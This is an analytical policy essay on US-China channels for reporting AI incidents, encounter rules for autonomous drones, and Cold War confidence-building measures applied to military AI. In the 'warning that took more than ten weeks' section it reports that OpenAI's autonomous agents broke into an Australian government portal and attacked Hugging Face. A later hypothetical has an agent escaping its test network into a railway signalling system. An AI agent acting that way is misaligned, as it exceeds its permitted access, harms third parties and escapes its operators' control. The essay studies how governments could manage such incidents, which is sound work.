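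| | Hotline (1963) | Risk reduction centres (1987, extended 2013) | US-Chinese AI channel (late November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends | Heads of government | Duty staff for their governments | No office announced |
| Trigger | An "emergency", undefined | Events listed in treaties, urgent cyber incidents, other matters by choice | "Serious incidents", undefined |
| Proof of origin | Key tapes supplied through embassies | A dedicated link between two known offices | Not announced |
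| Deadline | Prompt delivery to the leader, none for a reply | Set by each treaty for its own notices | Not announced |

### The military line

The two armed forces are negotiating separately. On 26 September the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that both sides would speed up work on a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention and complete it. A working group of the two defence departments met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a report from the *South China Morning Post*. Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the People's Liberation Army spoke for China. They recognised the importance of practical ways to communicate and discussed further channels. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

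This line could matter more than the AI channel in cases of miscalculation in the field. If Beijing had asked in the spring of 2026 why armed Americans were about to board a Chinese ship, Special Operations Command would have had the answer, not the Treasury. Neither government has explained how the two lines would connect. A practical rule would be that whichever office receives a message first passes it to the other at once, before establishing whether AI was involved.

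### What counts as an incident

In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks whether the channel would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, likewise puts a shared classification of risks first on its list for the November round. The next item is deciding which events to report, how soon and with what information, and what should follow if a state fails to report.

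*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents: Provisional Recommendations* sorts incidents by cause. The proposed channel would handle malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state groups and unintended effects across borders. Clearly adversarial incidents that one side attributes to the other state would go elsewhere. This would keep the channel out of the most bitter disputes, but the cause of an incident is often unknown in the first hours. CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University, warns that states could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. The channel could not help a state find out whether it had been attacked if the state had to rule out an attack before using it.

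Negotiators could instead define the trigger by effect, for example by requiring each state to report when software run from its territory enters the other's government, military or infrastructure networks without permission, whatever the reason. The US-Soviet accidents agreement of 1971 is a precedent. It required immediate notice of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Because the agreement covered "unexplained" incidents, a state did not have to know the cause before giving notice.

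The threshold also has to keep the number of messages manageable. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that CLTR, a British research organisation, recorded 306 cases of AI systems out of control in July 2026 alone, or about ten a day. Most were presumably of no interest to a foreign government, and a duty officer who received all of them would soon stop reading carefully. The commentary adds that someone has to judge what counts as a serious threat to national security, and that Beijing does not want Washington to set the standard alone.

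The Chinese wish for consequences when a state fails to report an incident is at odds with the American-style preference for a voluntary channel. Penalties might make reporting more regular, but they also give each government a reason to decide that an embarrassing event was not an incident. Without inspectors, the second effect could easily be larger. A modest compromise would be to require states to explain, at the next regular meeting, why they did not report a known incident.

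### Who answers

The US National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American delegation in the earlier round of AI talks, while several Chinese ministries and regulators took part in support, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Beijing seemed to see the dialogue as one pillar of the wider relationship, while Washington saw it more as specialised risk management. In September 2026 the leads were Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade talks. Huxiu could not identify a Chinese office that had taken on the incident line.

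A crisis channel authorised by two senior politicians still needs officials to staff it around the clock. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". The duty officer needs to be able to reach the laboratory or military unit that runs the system, and needs permission to send a first notice before every ministry has approved the wording. If a private company runs the system, a warning has to pass from its engineers to their managers, their government, the foreign government and finally the operator of the affected network, and it can be delayed at each step.

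### A warning that took more than ten weeks

OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, The Straits Times reports. An agent reportedly gained access to the portal in June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, at least 72 days later. The delay occurred even though Australia is a close ally of the United States and OpenAI had no military secret to protect there. A state would be more reluctant to warn a rival about an incident involving a military AI agent.

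Those dates do not show how much of the delay came from failing to notice and how much from failing to tell others. The delay in noticing is clearer in the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found out four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report of August 2026.

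A deadline that runs from the event would therefore be impossible to meet in some of the most important cases. A deadline that runs from discovery is realistic. For example, it could require a first notice within two hours, with any gaps marked, and further reports at fixed times. But this gives governments an incentive to discover incidents slowly, so the victim should also be able to start the process. It could send a list of suspicious network addresses and ask whether anyone on the other side recognises them, which would have been useful on 14 July.

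### A sample notice

Suppose that the northern state's exercise near the southern border has begun. A contractor of the northern army is testing an AI agent that plans rail transport, and the agent gets into the southern railway's signalling network. To the southern general staff, this looks like preparation to stop reinforcements from reaching the border. The northern duty officer sends this message over an encrypted link:

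> This is the first report under Notice 14, sent by the northern incident centre to the southern incident centre on 3 March at 06:20 UTC. At about 02:10 UTC, a software agent run by a contractor of our army gained access to your signalling network in the border district. We do not know how it left its test network. It copied timetables from the two servers listed below. We have no sign that it changed any settings, but cannot exclude it. We cut its connection at 05:55, and traffic from the three listed addresses should have stopped then. Please tell us if it has not. No northern authority ordered this access. We accept responsibility for any damage. We will send the next report at 08:20, even if we have nothing new.

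The message decoded correctly, so the southern officer can be confident that it came from the northern centre. But the message may still be false, even if the northern centre believes it. Another northern agency could have used the agent without telling the duty officer.

The sentence denying any order is almost worthless as evidence, since an attacker would write it too. The south can easily confirm the halt at 05:55 in its own records, but the halt shows only that the north could control the agent at that time, and a suspicious reader will conclude that the north could control it at 02:10 as well. The list of servers is better evidence. If southern engineers had found only one of them, they learned from the notice about a break-in they had missed, and an attacker who wrote it would have given up useful access. However, a careful attacker might still disclose two servers to protect five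 others.

The same reasoning in numbers uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{notice})}{P(\text{accident}\mid\text{notice})}=\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{accident})}\times\frac{P(\text{notice}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{notice}\mid\text{accident})}$$

In an invented example, the south initially thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely. It expects a bare denial after 60% of accidents and 40% of attacks, so receiving one lowers its estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50% to 40%. A notice that grants access and accepts responsibility is rarer in both cases, because the sender has more to lose by sending it. If the south expects such a notice after 30% of accidents but only 2% of attacks, receiving one lowers its estimate to about 6%. The pattern does not depend on these particular figures. A notice is more persuasive when an attacker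 would have been less willing to send it.

A successful channel can also make silence dangerous, because the lack of a notice becomes evidence of an attack. Suppose the south expects a notice within hours after 90% of accidents, and a false one after 40% of attacks. If no notice arrives, the chance of an attack rises from 50% to 86%. But OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to identify its own agents. A southern government that trusted the channel to be prompt would take such a delay as a sign of guilt, even if the owner didn't yet know its agents were responsible.

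The north could prepare in advance to support its claim that nobody ordered the access. Each day its contractor could compute a hash of the agent's activity log, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the log, and deposit it with the southern centre. After an incident the contractor would hand over the log, and southern experts could confirm that nobody had edited it after the hashes were deposited. They still could not tell whether the log was complete, or whether an officer had given an order by telephone. Evidence that the same agent had strayed into northern or third-country networks would also help, because nobody is likely to have ordered that. Logs and hashes would only partly address a concern that Christopher LaRoche raised in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as The Straits Times reports. He wrote that it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure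 the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

On the morning of 3 March, the southern government might well believe that the north wanted to keep the matter small, and that the south could safely wait until 08:20 while engineers checked the signals, even though it would probably not yet believe that the access was an accident. Those two extra hours would be useful. Southern officials might still refuse to say whether the traffic had stopped, because their answer would reveal how well they can detect an intruder.

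### When nobody picks up

The most common objection to crisis channels is that governments close them when they need them most. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended the hotline with the United States. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but used it little, according to UA.News. In February 2023, just after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. China chose not to talk in both cases. Refusing to talk is an easy way to express anger, and Chinese officials have worried that a reliable safety line would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China's coast.

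Supporters reply that modest, regular, technical talks are more likely to last than ambitious ones. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body that draws on the experience of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which US and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that the two governments can sustain such talks if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. But Beijing cancelled the maritime talks, among others, in August 2022, and they did not resume until 2024. The US-Russian centres are a more encouraging precedent because they kept operating after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. However, they had by then handled daily traffic for more than three decades, a record that a new US-Chinese channel would lack.

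Written messages help a little with this problem. A minister can leave a phone unanswered, but a text sent to a staffed office conveys its facts even if the recipients cannot reply for political reasons. Negotiators could therefore agree that each side will keep receiving notices when it has suspended everything else. Beijing could still break that promise, but it would lose more information by refusing the notices than by declining a call.

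States can also use these channels to deceive each other. In 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who passed private messages between Khrushchev and the Kennedy brothers, assured the Kennedys that the weapons going to Cuba were purely defensive. A channel for AI incidents would make lying easier, because a state could attack a network on purpose, report a runaway agent and expect its victim to hold back. Having this excuse ready in advance might even make attacks more attractive.

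Receivers can protect themselves by checking each notice without relaxing their defenses in response. They can also track how often a sender reports accidents, since a third one on the same railway would be hard to believe. The sample notice adds a further safeguard by accepting responsibility. If a state owes repair and compensation whether or not anyone gave an order, an attacker gains much less by claiming an accident. This liability also discourages honest notices, because some governments would rather stay silent than accept it.

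## Rules for encounters with uncrewed and autonomous systems

Encounter rules tell commanders which manoeuvres to avoid and how to signal their next move when ships or aircraft of rival forces meet. They apply earlier than crisis channels, which are used after something alarming has happened. The best-known set of encounter rules is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 and which the main proposal for autonomous craft uses as its starting point.

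### The 1972 agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews often buzzed, bumped and shadowed each other. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the carrier USS *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed, killing its whole crew. Washington had proposed talks that spring, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions of talks because they kept to practical matters and avoided political attention.

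*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) goes through the rules article by article. For example, a Soviet destroyer following an American carrier that is launching aircraft may keep watching, but it must follow the international rules against collisions, stay well clear and not hinder the carrier's formation. It may not simulate an attack, launch anything towards a passing ship or shine lights on its bridge. Pilots may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

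US and Soviet ships in sight of each other signal with international codes or signals the two navies have agreed on. The state responsible for a dangerous activity on the high seas, such as a missile test, warns sailors and pilots three to five days ahead, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After a collision, the US Navy gives its account to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet navy gives its own to the American attaché in Moscow.

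Delegations from the two navies also meet every year. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped", according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). The Soviets also complained about how American pilots approached and flew alongside their bombers. The talks stayed cordial even after the US defence secretary forbade the 1982 delegation to travel overnight outside Moscow. The American and Russian navies were still holding them in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

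### Did it reduce incidents?

Pedrozo, citing a retired admiral, writes that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. But the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a book review, gives a total of just over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. At 40 a year, incidents with the Soviet navy alone would have passed that total within eight years. The two counts must use different definitions, so they can't be combined to show a trend.

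The timing also makes it hard to credit the agreement with reducing incidents. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) describes a marked drop from late 1968 through 1969, well before any agreement. Incidents rose again in 1970, when a Soviet exercise put more than 200 ships to sea, so a comparison that starts in that year starts from a high count. By 1972, relations were also improving and Soviet spy ships were working off American coasts, so both navies had something to lose from harassment.

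Cases where a complaint ended a specific practice are better evidence. The naval historian Winkler (2016) reports in *Trust Began with a Lie* that Soviet ships harassed American vessels after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and stopped once the US Navy protested through the agreement. Pedrozo adds that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war without a serious incident. The agreement probably helped, though its effect can't be measured. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, eventually signed such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

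It helped much less when the two governments disagreed about where ships were allowed to go. In 1988, off Crimea, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters that Moscow said the American ships had no right to enter.

### From captains to software

Soviet naval leaders wanted an agreement partly because they worried about young officers who lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill for command, according to a Soviet interpreter's private remark during the negotiations, reported by Redden and Saunders. An admiral who sends an autonomous boat into a disputed strait has much the same worry. A human captain can work out how to follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" (an example from CNAS), but software may keep following its programmed rules long after they have stopped making sense.

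In their CNAS study, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for air and sea. States would agree on how their autonomous craft behave near each other, share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult after incidents. They could use radar to check whether a drone kept its distance, without inspecting its code. The agreement would need a new text because the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement defines aircraft as "manned" and warships as having a crew.

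It would also need more precise wording. "Well clear" is enough for a captain, but a programmer needs a number. The 1972 negotiators set up a committee to study fixed distances, and the conflict between those and general rules of conduct was never resolved, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A little geometry shows why one number is hard to choose. Suppose two drones approach head-on, each at speed $v$, and only one turns away. To keep a separation of at least $s$, it is enough for that drone to react at a distance

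$$D = s + 2v\tau + \left(1+\frac{\pi}{2}\right)\frac{v^2}{g\tan\varphi}$$

where $\tau$ is the delay before it begins to turn, $\varphi$ its bank angle and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The middle term is the distance the two drones close during the delay. The last term covers the turn itself, during which one drone is still moving forward and the other keeps coming.

With a separation of 500 metres, a five-second delay, a 30-degree bank and a speed of 60 metres per second, $D$ is about 2.7 kilometres, and at twice that speed it is about 8.2 kilometres. In practice, a 500-metre rule therefore requires a certain sensor range, and a small, slow drone might comply easily while a fast one could not. Negotiators could set distances by class of aircraft, or set the separation and leave each state to work out when its own craft must turn.

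| Rule | What the software needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a minimum distance | The other craft's range and speed, and an early turn | Small drones are hard to detect several kilometres away |
| Respond to a warning | A short list of signals, each with one set response | Signals that are faked or not on the list |
| Follow a known default when the link is lost | A stored exit route that avoids borders, and a "link lost" code to broadcast | A rival can trigger the default by jamming |
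| Do not fire first | A definition of being fired on | Flares, dumped fuel and lasers |
| Stay out of closed areas | Stored boundaries and a reliable position | False navigation signals can shift the drone's apparent position |
| Show that the craft is uncrewed | A light, paint scheme or radio code | The marking is optional, so it can mislead |

Horowitz and Scharre compare marking a drone's level of autonomy to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. The pilot is showing real missiles, but a state can paint any marking it likes on a drone. They also point out that levels of autonomy are unclear, since one craft may have several modes, and that operators have misunderstood their own automated systems, sometimes with fatal results. Marking only whether anyone is on board would be more practical, because the other side has some chance of checking it.

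CNAS suggests closing demilitarised zones, airliner routes or disputed waters to autonomous craft. There is a precedent in the 1989 *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities*, which let the United States and the Soviet Union jointly designate "special caution areas". States may refuse closures where the risk is highest, since keeping drones out of disputed waters can look like giving up a claim to them. Closures work best where both sides already accept that a dispute exists.

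### Two patrol drones

Suppose the northern and southern states from the earlier example each fly a patrol drone over an international bay at the end of their border, and the drones meet head-on. The northern drone has instructions to approach and photograph unknown aircraft. The southern drone treats anything that comes within a kilometre as a threat and jams its radio link.

The northern drone, cut off from its operator, defaults to flying home by the shortest route, which crosses a corner of southern territory. Southern radar operators see an aircraft that came close, stopped answering and then turned inland, and they shoot it down, even though both programs worked as designed. The northern operators know only that someone jammed their drone over international water and that it never came back.

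With agreed rules, both drones broadcast that they are uncrewed, and both turn right at 2.7 kilometres, as ships do when they meet head-on. The rules also forbid jamming. If a fault cuts the northern drone's link, the drone broadcasts the "link lost" code and heads out to sea on a route the north declared in advance. A southern officer can check on radar within a minute or so whether it is keeping to that route. The code gives it no right to cross the border, so the north would gain little by faking a lost link. The next day both sides exchange their records through the attachés.

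The other side can exploit a drone's predictable behaviour, however. If the south knows that a northern drone always turns away at 2.7 kilometres, it can force the drone out of the bay by flying at it. If drones leave by default when they lose their link, jamming is an even easier way to clear the bay. The 1989 agreement also restricted interference with command networks, but a jammer is harder to identify than a ship that rams another. The annual review would have to deal with this kind of abuse, which it could do only if both sides kept good records of each encounter.

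On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Belarus said that jamming had sent some of them off course and that it had warned Poland about them, but the Polish government considered the incursion deliberate. If Russia had declared beforehand what its drones do by default when they lose their signal, Polish officers could at least have compared the flight paths with the declaration. However, these were attack drones in a war, and a state at war is unlikely to publish such a declaration.

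### When nobody is on board

Rules for drones would matter less if governments treated the loss of a drone as unimportant. Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this in *Wargame of Drones* with 28 players who had military experience, randomly assigned to seven teams that each acted as a US military planning cell. In every game, a fictional country shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally, and the team had 30 minutes to write a response. Four teams lost a Predator drone, and the other three lost a crewed aircraft and the four people on board.

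All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four teams that lost a drone did. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever the aircraft, there was a 1 in 35 chance that all three would be in the crewed group. In the discussions, players joked about the lost drone, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". An officer on a team that had lost a crew said that the gloves were off.

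The crewed aircraft cost about four times as much as the drone, but the teams that lost the crewed aircraft discussed its crew and never mentioned money. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

All the players were American, no elected politician took part, and nobody played the other side. But real cases mostly fit the finding. Russia took no visible action after Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria after Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later. When Iran destroyed a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States replied with a cyberattack. That case is less reassuring than its outcome suggests,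 because Trump had first approved air strikes and called them off at the last moment.

Several players on the drone teams worried that doing nothing after losing a drone would invite more attacks. One team planned to send fighter escorts with future drones, which would put pilots back in danger. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if losses mount, and sooner for states with few drones.

States may also shoot down drones more often because the consequences are small. A second wargame by Lin-Greenberg supports this, and *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg's earlier summary of the research, argues that drones make disputes more frequent but less intense. Whether the total danger rises depends on which effect is larger. If the loss of a drone is a tenth as likely to lead to war as the loss of a crewed aircraft, replacing crewed aircraft with drones reduces the danger only if losses grow less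 than tenfold. Nobody has good figures for either quantity. The research also shows a drawback of marking drones with a light that means "uncrewed", because a rival that sees the light knows that shooting won't kill anyone.

According to the US military, two Russian Su-27 fighters flew close to an American MQ-9 surveillance drone over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023 and dumped fuel on it, and one then struck its propeller. The operators had to bring the drone down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had flown into an area it had closed because of the war in Ukraine. The United States protested, released video of the fuel dumping and the damaged propeller, and continued its drone flights. Four months later, a Russian fighter over Syria damaged another MQ-9 with a flare.

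The Russian pilots took risks they might have avoided near a crew, and the United States did not retaliate with force. The 1972 agreement would have offered little help even if both governments had wanted to use it, because the drone was not "manned". The "shoot-second" rule that CNAS suggests for autonomous craft would also have been hard to apply if the drone had been armed and autonomous, because its software would have had to classify dumped fuel as an attack or not. The United States had also never accepted the closed area, which Russia had declared alone.

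### The Pacific codes

The United States and China have had their own encounter arrangements since 1998, when they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It kept many provisions of the 1972 agreement, including the annual meetings, but left out the earlier agreement's special signalling system, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Redden and Saunders call it vaguer than the 1972 agreement and say the Americans came to the meetings to discuss tactical procedures, while the Chinese came to discuss wider political and military disputes.

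More detailed rules followed in 2014, when the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a forum of the region's navies, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of safety procedures and signals. The United States and China signed a memorandum on air and sea encounters the same year and added an annex on air encounters in 2015. Horowitz and Scharre treat the bilateral agreements as building blocks for an agreement on autonomous craft, rather than as rules that already cover such craft. The word "warship" may not cover a robot boat, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its crew. The status of uncrewed craft became a practical issue in December 2016, when a Chinese navy vessel picked up an American underwater drone off the Philippines, near the US survey ship that was about to recover it. China returned the drone five days later.

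US-Chinese incidents have continued despite the codes. Redden and Saunders had already concluded in 2012 that the rules were adequate and the problem was China's motives. Beijing regards American surveillance off its coast as hostile, and harasses the ships and aircraft to make the missions riskier. Redden and Saunders compare this to what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". The threat is somewhat weaker against a drone, because the United States has no crew to worry about, but harassment is also safer for China. If both sides send drones, neither has much to fear from a collision, and fear of what a collision might lead to was probably the main reason for the 1972 agreement.

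Pedrozo raises a practical objection to a US-Chinese version of that agreement. Between 2005 and 2009, most of the harassment came from Chinese civilian agencies. In 2009, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels tried to snag the cable that the USNS *Impeccable* was towing. An agreement between navies would not have applied to those ships. A modern agreement would have the same gap if it left out drones that coastguards, contractors or fishing fleets operate, so it should cover every craft that a government directs.

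Such rules have drawn some Chinese interest. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, called for confidence-building measures that included military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. The memorandum on crisis communication and prevention that the two defence departments discussed in November 2026 would be an obvious place for a modest first rule, such as a shared radio code for a drone that has lost its control link. Neither government has announced that the talks cover uncrewed craft.

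## Declarations, advance notice and exchanges about military AI

European states have announced large military exercises to each other since 1975, and they later agreed on longer notice, inspections and compulsory invitations for observers. Rivals made good use of this system at the end of the Cold War, but it did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022. Some researchers want to extend the system to military AI, and an AI version would have to take both experiences into account.

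### From Helsinki to Vienna

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states promised to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The promise was political rather than legal, and hosts could choose whether to invite observers. On Soviet territory it applied only within 250 kilometres of the European borders, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986). In 1981, while the Solidarity movement was challenging the communist government in Poland, the Soviet Union announced a very large exercise nearby without giving the number of troops.

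The Stockholm Document of 1986 closed most of these gaps. States had to announce land exercises of at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks 42 days ahead, on a standard form that asked for the purpose, dates and area as well as the numbers. One military man told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the negotiators included tanks because they are easier to count on satellite photographs than men. Above 17,000 troops, the host had to invite observers from every other state. Exercises of more than 40,000 troops had to appear in a calendar that states exchanged each November for the following year. Those above 75,000 needed a further year's warning, so a government that wanted to disguise an invasion force of that size as an exercise would have had to declare the exercise more than a year ahead.

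The most important change was inspection, which the Soviet Union accepted only in the late summer of 1986. The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986) lets a state that suspects an unannounced exercise request an inspection, giving its reasons and the coordinates of the area. The host must agree within 24 hours, and a dispute about the reasons does not delay the visit. Up to four inspectors may enter the country within 36 hours of the request and spend 48 hours inspecting the area, on the ground or from the air, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars. The host can keep them out of sensitive sites and vehicles, but must keep the closed areas as small as possible. The inspectors' report goes to every participating state. American inspectors first used the new right near Minsk in August 1987.

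No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. Friendly governments could have used up a host's quota with harmless visits, and the chairman added a statement that states would not exploit their alliances to get around the limits.

States found other ways round the rules. Critics in the Warsaw Pact complained that West Germany had cut several divisional exercises to between 10,000 and 12,000 troops, just below the threshold. Even so, the threshold may have done some good there, since smaller exercises are less alarming. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their exercise Zapad, 300 fewer than would have required them to invite observers. In that case the threshold mostly affected the number they declared, and NATO governments believed that the true number was much higher.

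A second gap concerned alerts, which are exercises held without warning to the troops involved. States need to notify others of an alert only when it starts, and under the Stockholm rules they did not have to admit observers for the first 72 hours. The exception makes sense, because an army has to test its readiness. But on 26 February 2014 Russia ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops while its forces were taking over Crimea.

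The Vienna Document replaced the Stockholm rules in 1990. States updated it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011, but full revisions stopped after war broke out in Ukraine in 2014, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. The OSCE, the 57-member organisation that grew out of the Helsinki conference, published the 2011 version, which keeps the notices, observers, calendars and inspections. This version also requires states to exchange data on their forces and defence plans every year, and to explain unusual activity when another state asks.

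| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Land exercises that require it | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | At least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy guns, mortars and rocket launchers |
| Observers | Optional | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, among other thresholds |
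| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country | Up to three a year in each country, plus visits to check the annual data |
| Unusual activity | No rule | A right to "timely clarification" | An explanation within 48 hours, then a meeting on request |

### Ukraine asks for an explanation

States had ignored the Vienna rules before. According to Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament, Russia did not give the required notice of its operations in Chechnya that year, nor did Croatia for its operations in the Krajina. Both were at war and did not want foreign officers watching.

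On 9 April 2021, Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain its military build-up near the Ukrainian border. Relations inside the OSCE were already poor. SHR Monitor's *2011 Vienna Document* records that two months earlier, senior Russian delegates had missed the organisation's seminar on military doctrine for the first time. Russia gave Ukraine no satisfactory explanation, but about two weeks later it announced a partial withdrawal.

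Ukraine asked again in February 2022. Russia did not answer within 48 hours, and an emergency meeting took place on 15 February. A Russian diplomatic source told the news agency RIA Novosti that the activity was not unusual and that the mechanism therefore did not apply. Russia was also holding an exercise in Belarus and said the number of participants would stay below the Vienna thresholds. NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops there. Many of them stayed after the exercise was due to end, and on 24 February they drove towards Kyiv.

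The simplest verdict is that the Vienna Document's measures failed. Russia violated the spirit of every chapter without visible penalty, refusing to explain itself to Ukraine and then invading. The document's defenders reply that the refusal was itself a warning, because a government with nothing to hide could have sent a short answer and invited a few inspectors.

Russia had also refused in April 2021 and had not invaded, which weakens this reply. Suppose an analyst thought an invasion and a bluff equally likely, and expected Russia to refuse in 95% of cases before an invasion and 70% of cases when it was bluffing. A refusal would then raise the estimated chance of invasion only from 50% to 58%. If Russia normally answered such requests and refused in just 10% of bluffs, the same refusal would raise the estimate to 90%. These figures are invented, but they show that a refusal is more informative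 when it comes from a state that has routinely answered such requests for years. Russia had stopped doing so well before 2022.

The United States and Britain had much better evidence and had publicly warned of an invasion for weeks. Hardly anyone would call the request a success, but it was probably more useful to governments that could not see the secret intelligence or did not trust it. It gave them a dated question, a deadline that had passed and a Russian excuse they could judge for themselves.

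In 2023 Russia stopped supplying the annual data on its forces. NATO can do much of the counting by satellite, but small states without satellites have more to lose. They also lose the right to ask about the figures, for example why a brigade has twice as many vehicles as the year before. The loss would be greater for AI, because satellites can't show who approves a target.

### What states could exchange about AI

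Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that states will not amend the document soon and proposes that they voluntarily apply parts of it to AI. The proposal starts with hardware. If a state sends a self-navigating drone along its border to collect intelligence, its neighbours will care more about why the drone is there than about how well its software works. Governments can explain the drone's purpose without revealing its code. They are unlikely to let anyone inspect the code, because doing so would expose weaknesses. Testers also do not yet agree on how to establish that such a system will behave as intended.

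This approach fits drones and armoured vehicles well, but not chatbots or decision-support systems such as Maven, which have no physical platform to count or mark. An exchange about AI would therefore have to include procedures as well as equipment. Miotto deliberately limits the study to the weapon types covered by the Vienna Document, so it also excludes warships and nuclear command.

*Doctrine* is the easiest subject to start with. Under the Vienna Document, chiefs of staff and other senior officials already meet to discuss changes in military doctrine, and Miotto would add AI to the agenda. The talks are more useful if the officers discuss a particular situation. For example, a northern general could explain what the army's drones do when jammed, and a southern general could explain what the south would conclude if it saw them turn inland. Puscas, in the UN disarmament institute's 2024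 report, suggests regular meetings between armed forces about such cases.

States can also describe the *approval chain*, the sequence of people who must agree before a system enters service or attacks a target. The United States has had a public directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, and the 2023 version named the senior officials who had to approve certain weapons before development and again before use. A rival that knows the chain can tell which office to call when something goes wrong. It also learns that some actions need high-level approval, so it may be alarmed by an accident that it assumes senior officials approved. A declaration should therefore distinguish what the rules require from what a faulty system can do without permission.

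*Testing practice* covers who tests a system, in what conditions, and what result would keep it out of service. A state can disclose this without publishing scores. *Legal review* checks whether a new weapon would break the laws of war. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, including China, to conduct these reviews, and the United States conducts them although it has not joined. Puscas proposes that states publish the steps and the departments involved, leaving out sensitive details. The south would want to know whether northern lawyers repeat the review after a software update, because an update can change which objects a drone treats as targets without changing the drone's appearance.

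*Notice of exercises* requires a threshold, which is hard to set. Nearly all exercises will soon use AI, if only in the software that orders fuel, so "exercises that use AI" would be too broad. A better trigger would be the number of uncrewed aircraft in the air at once within 100 kilometres of a border, or something else both sides can count, as they could count tanks in 1986. States would still cluster just below the limit. They could also change a fleet's behaviour overnight with a software update, which a rule requiring 42 days' notice would not cover unless it applied to new operating modes as well as movements.

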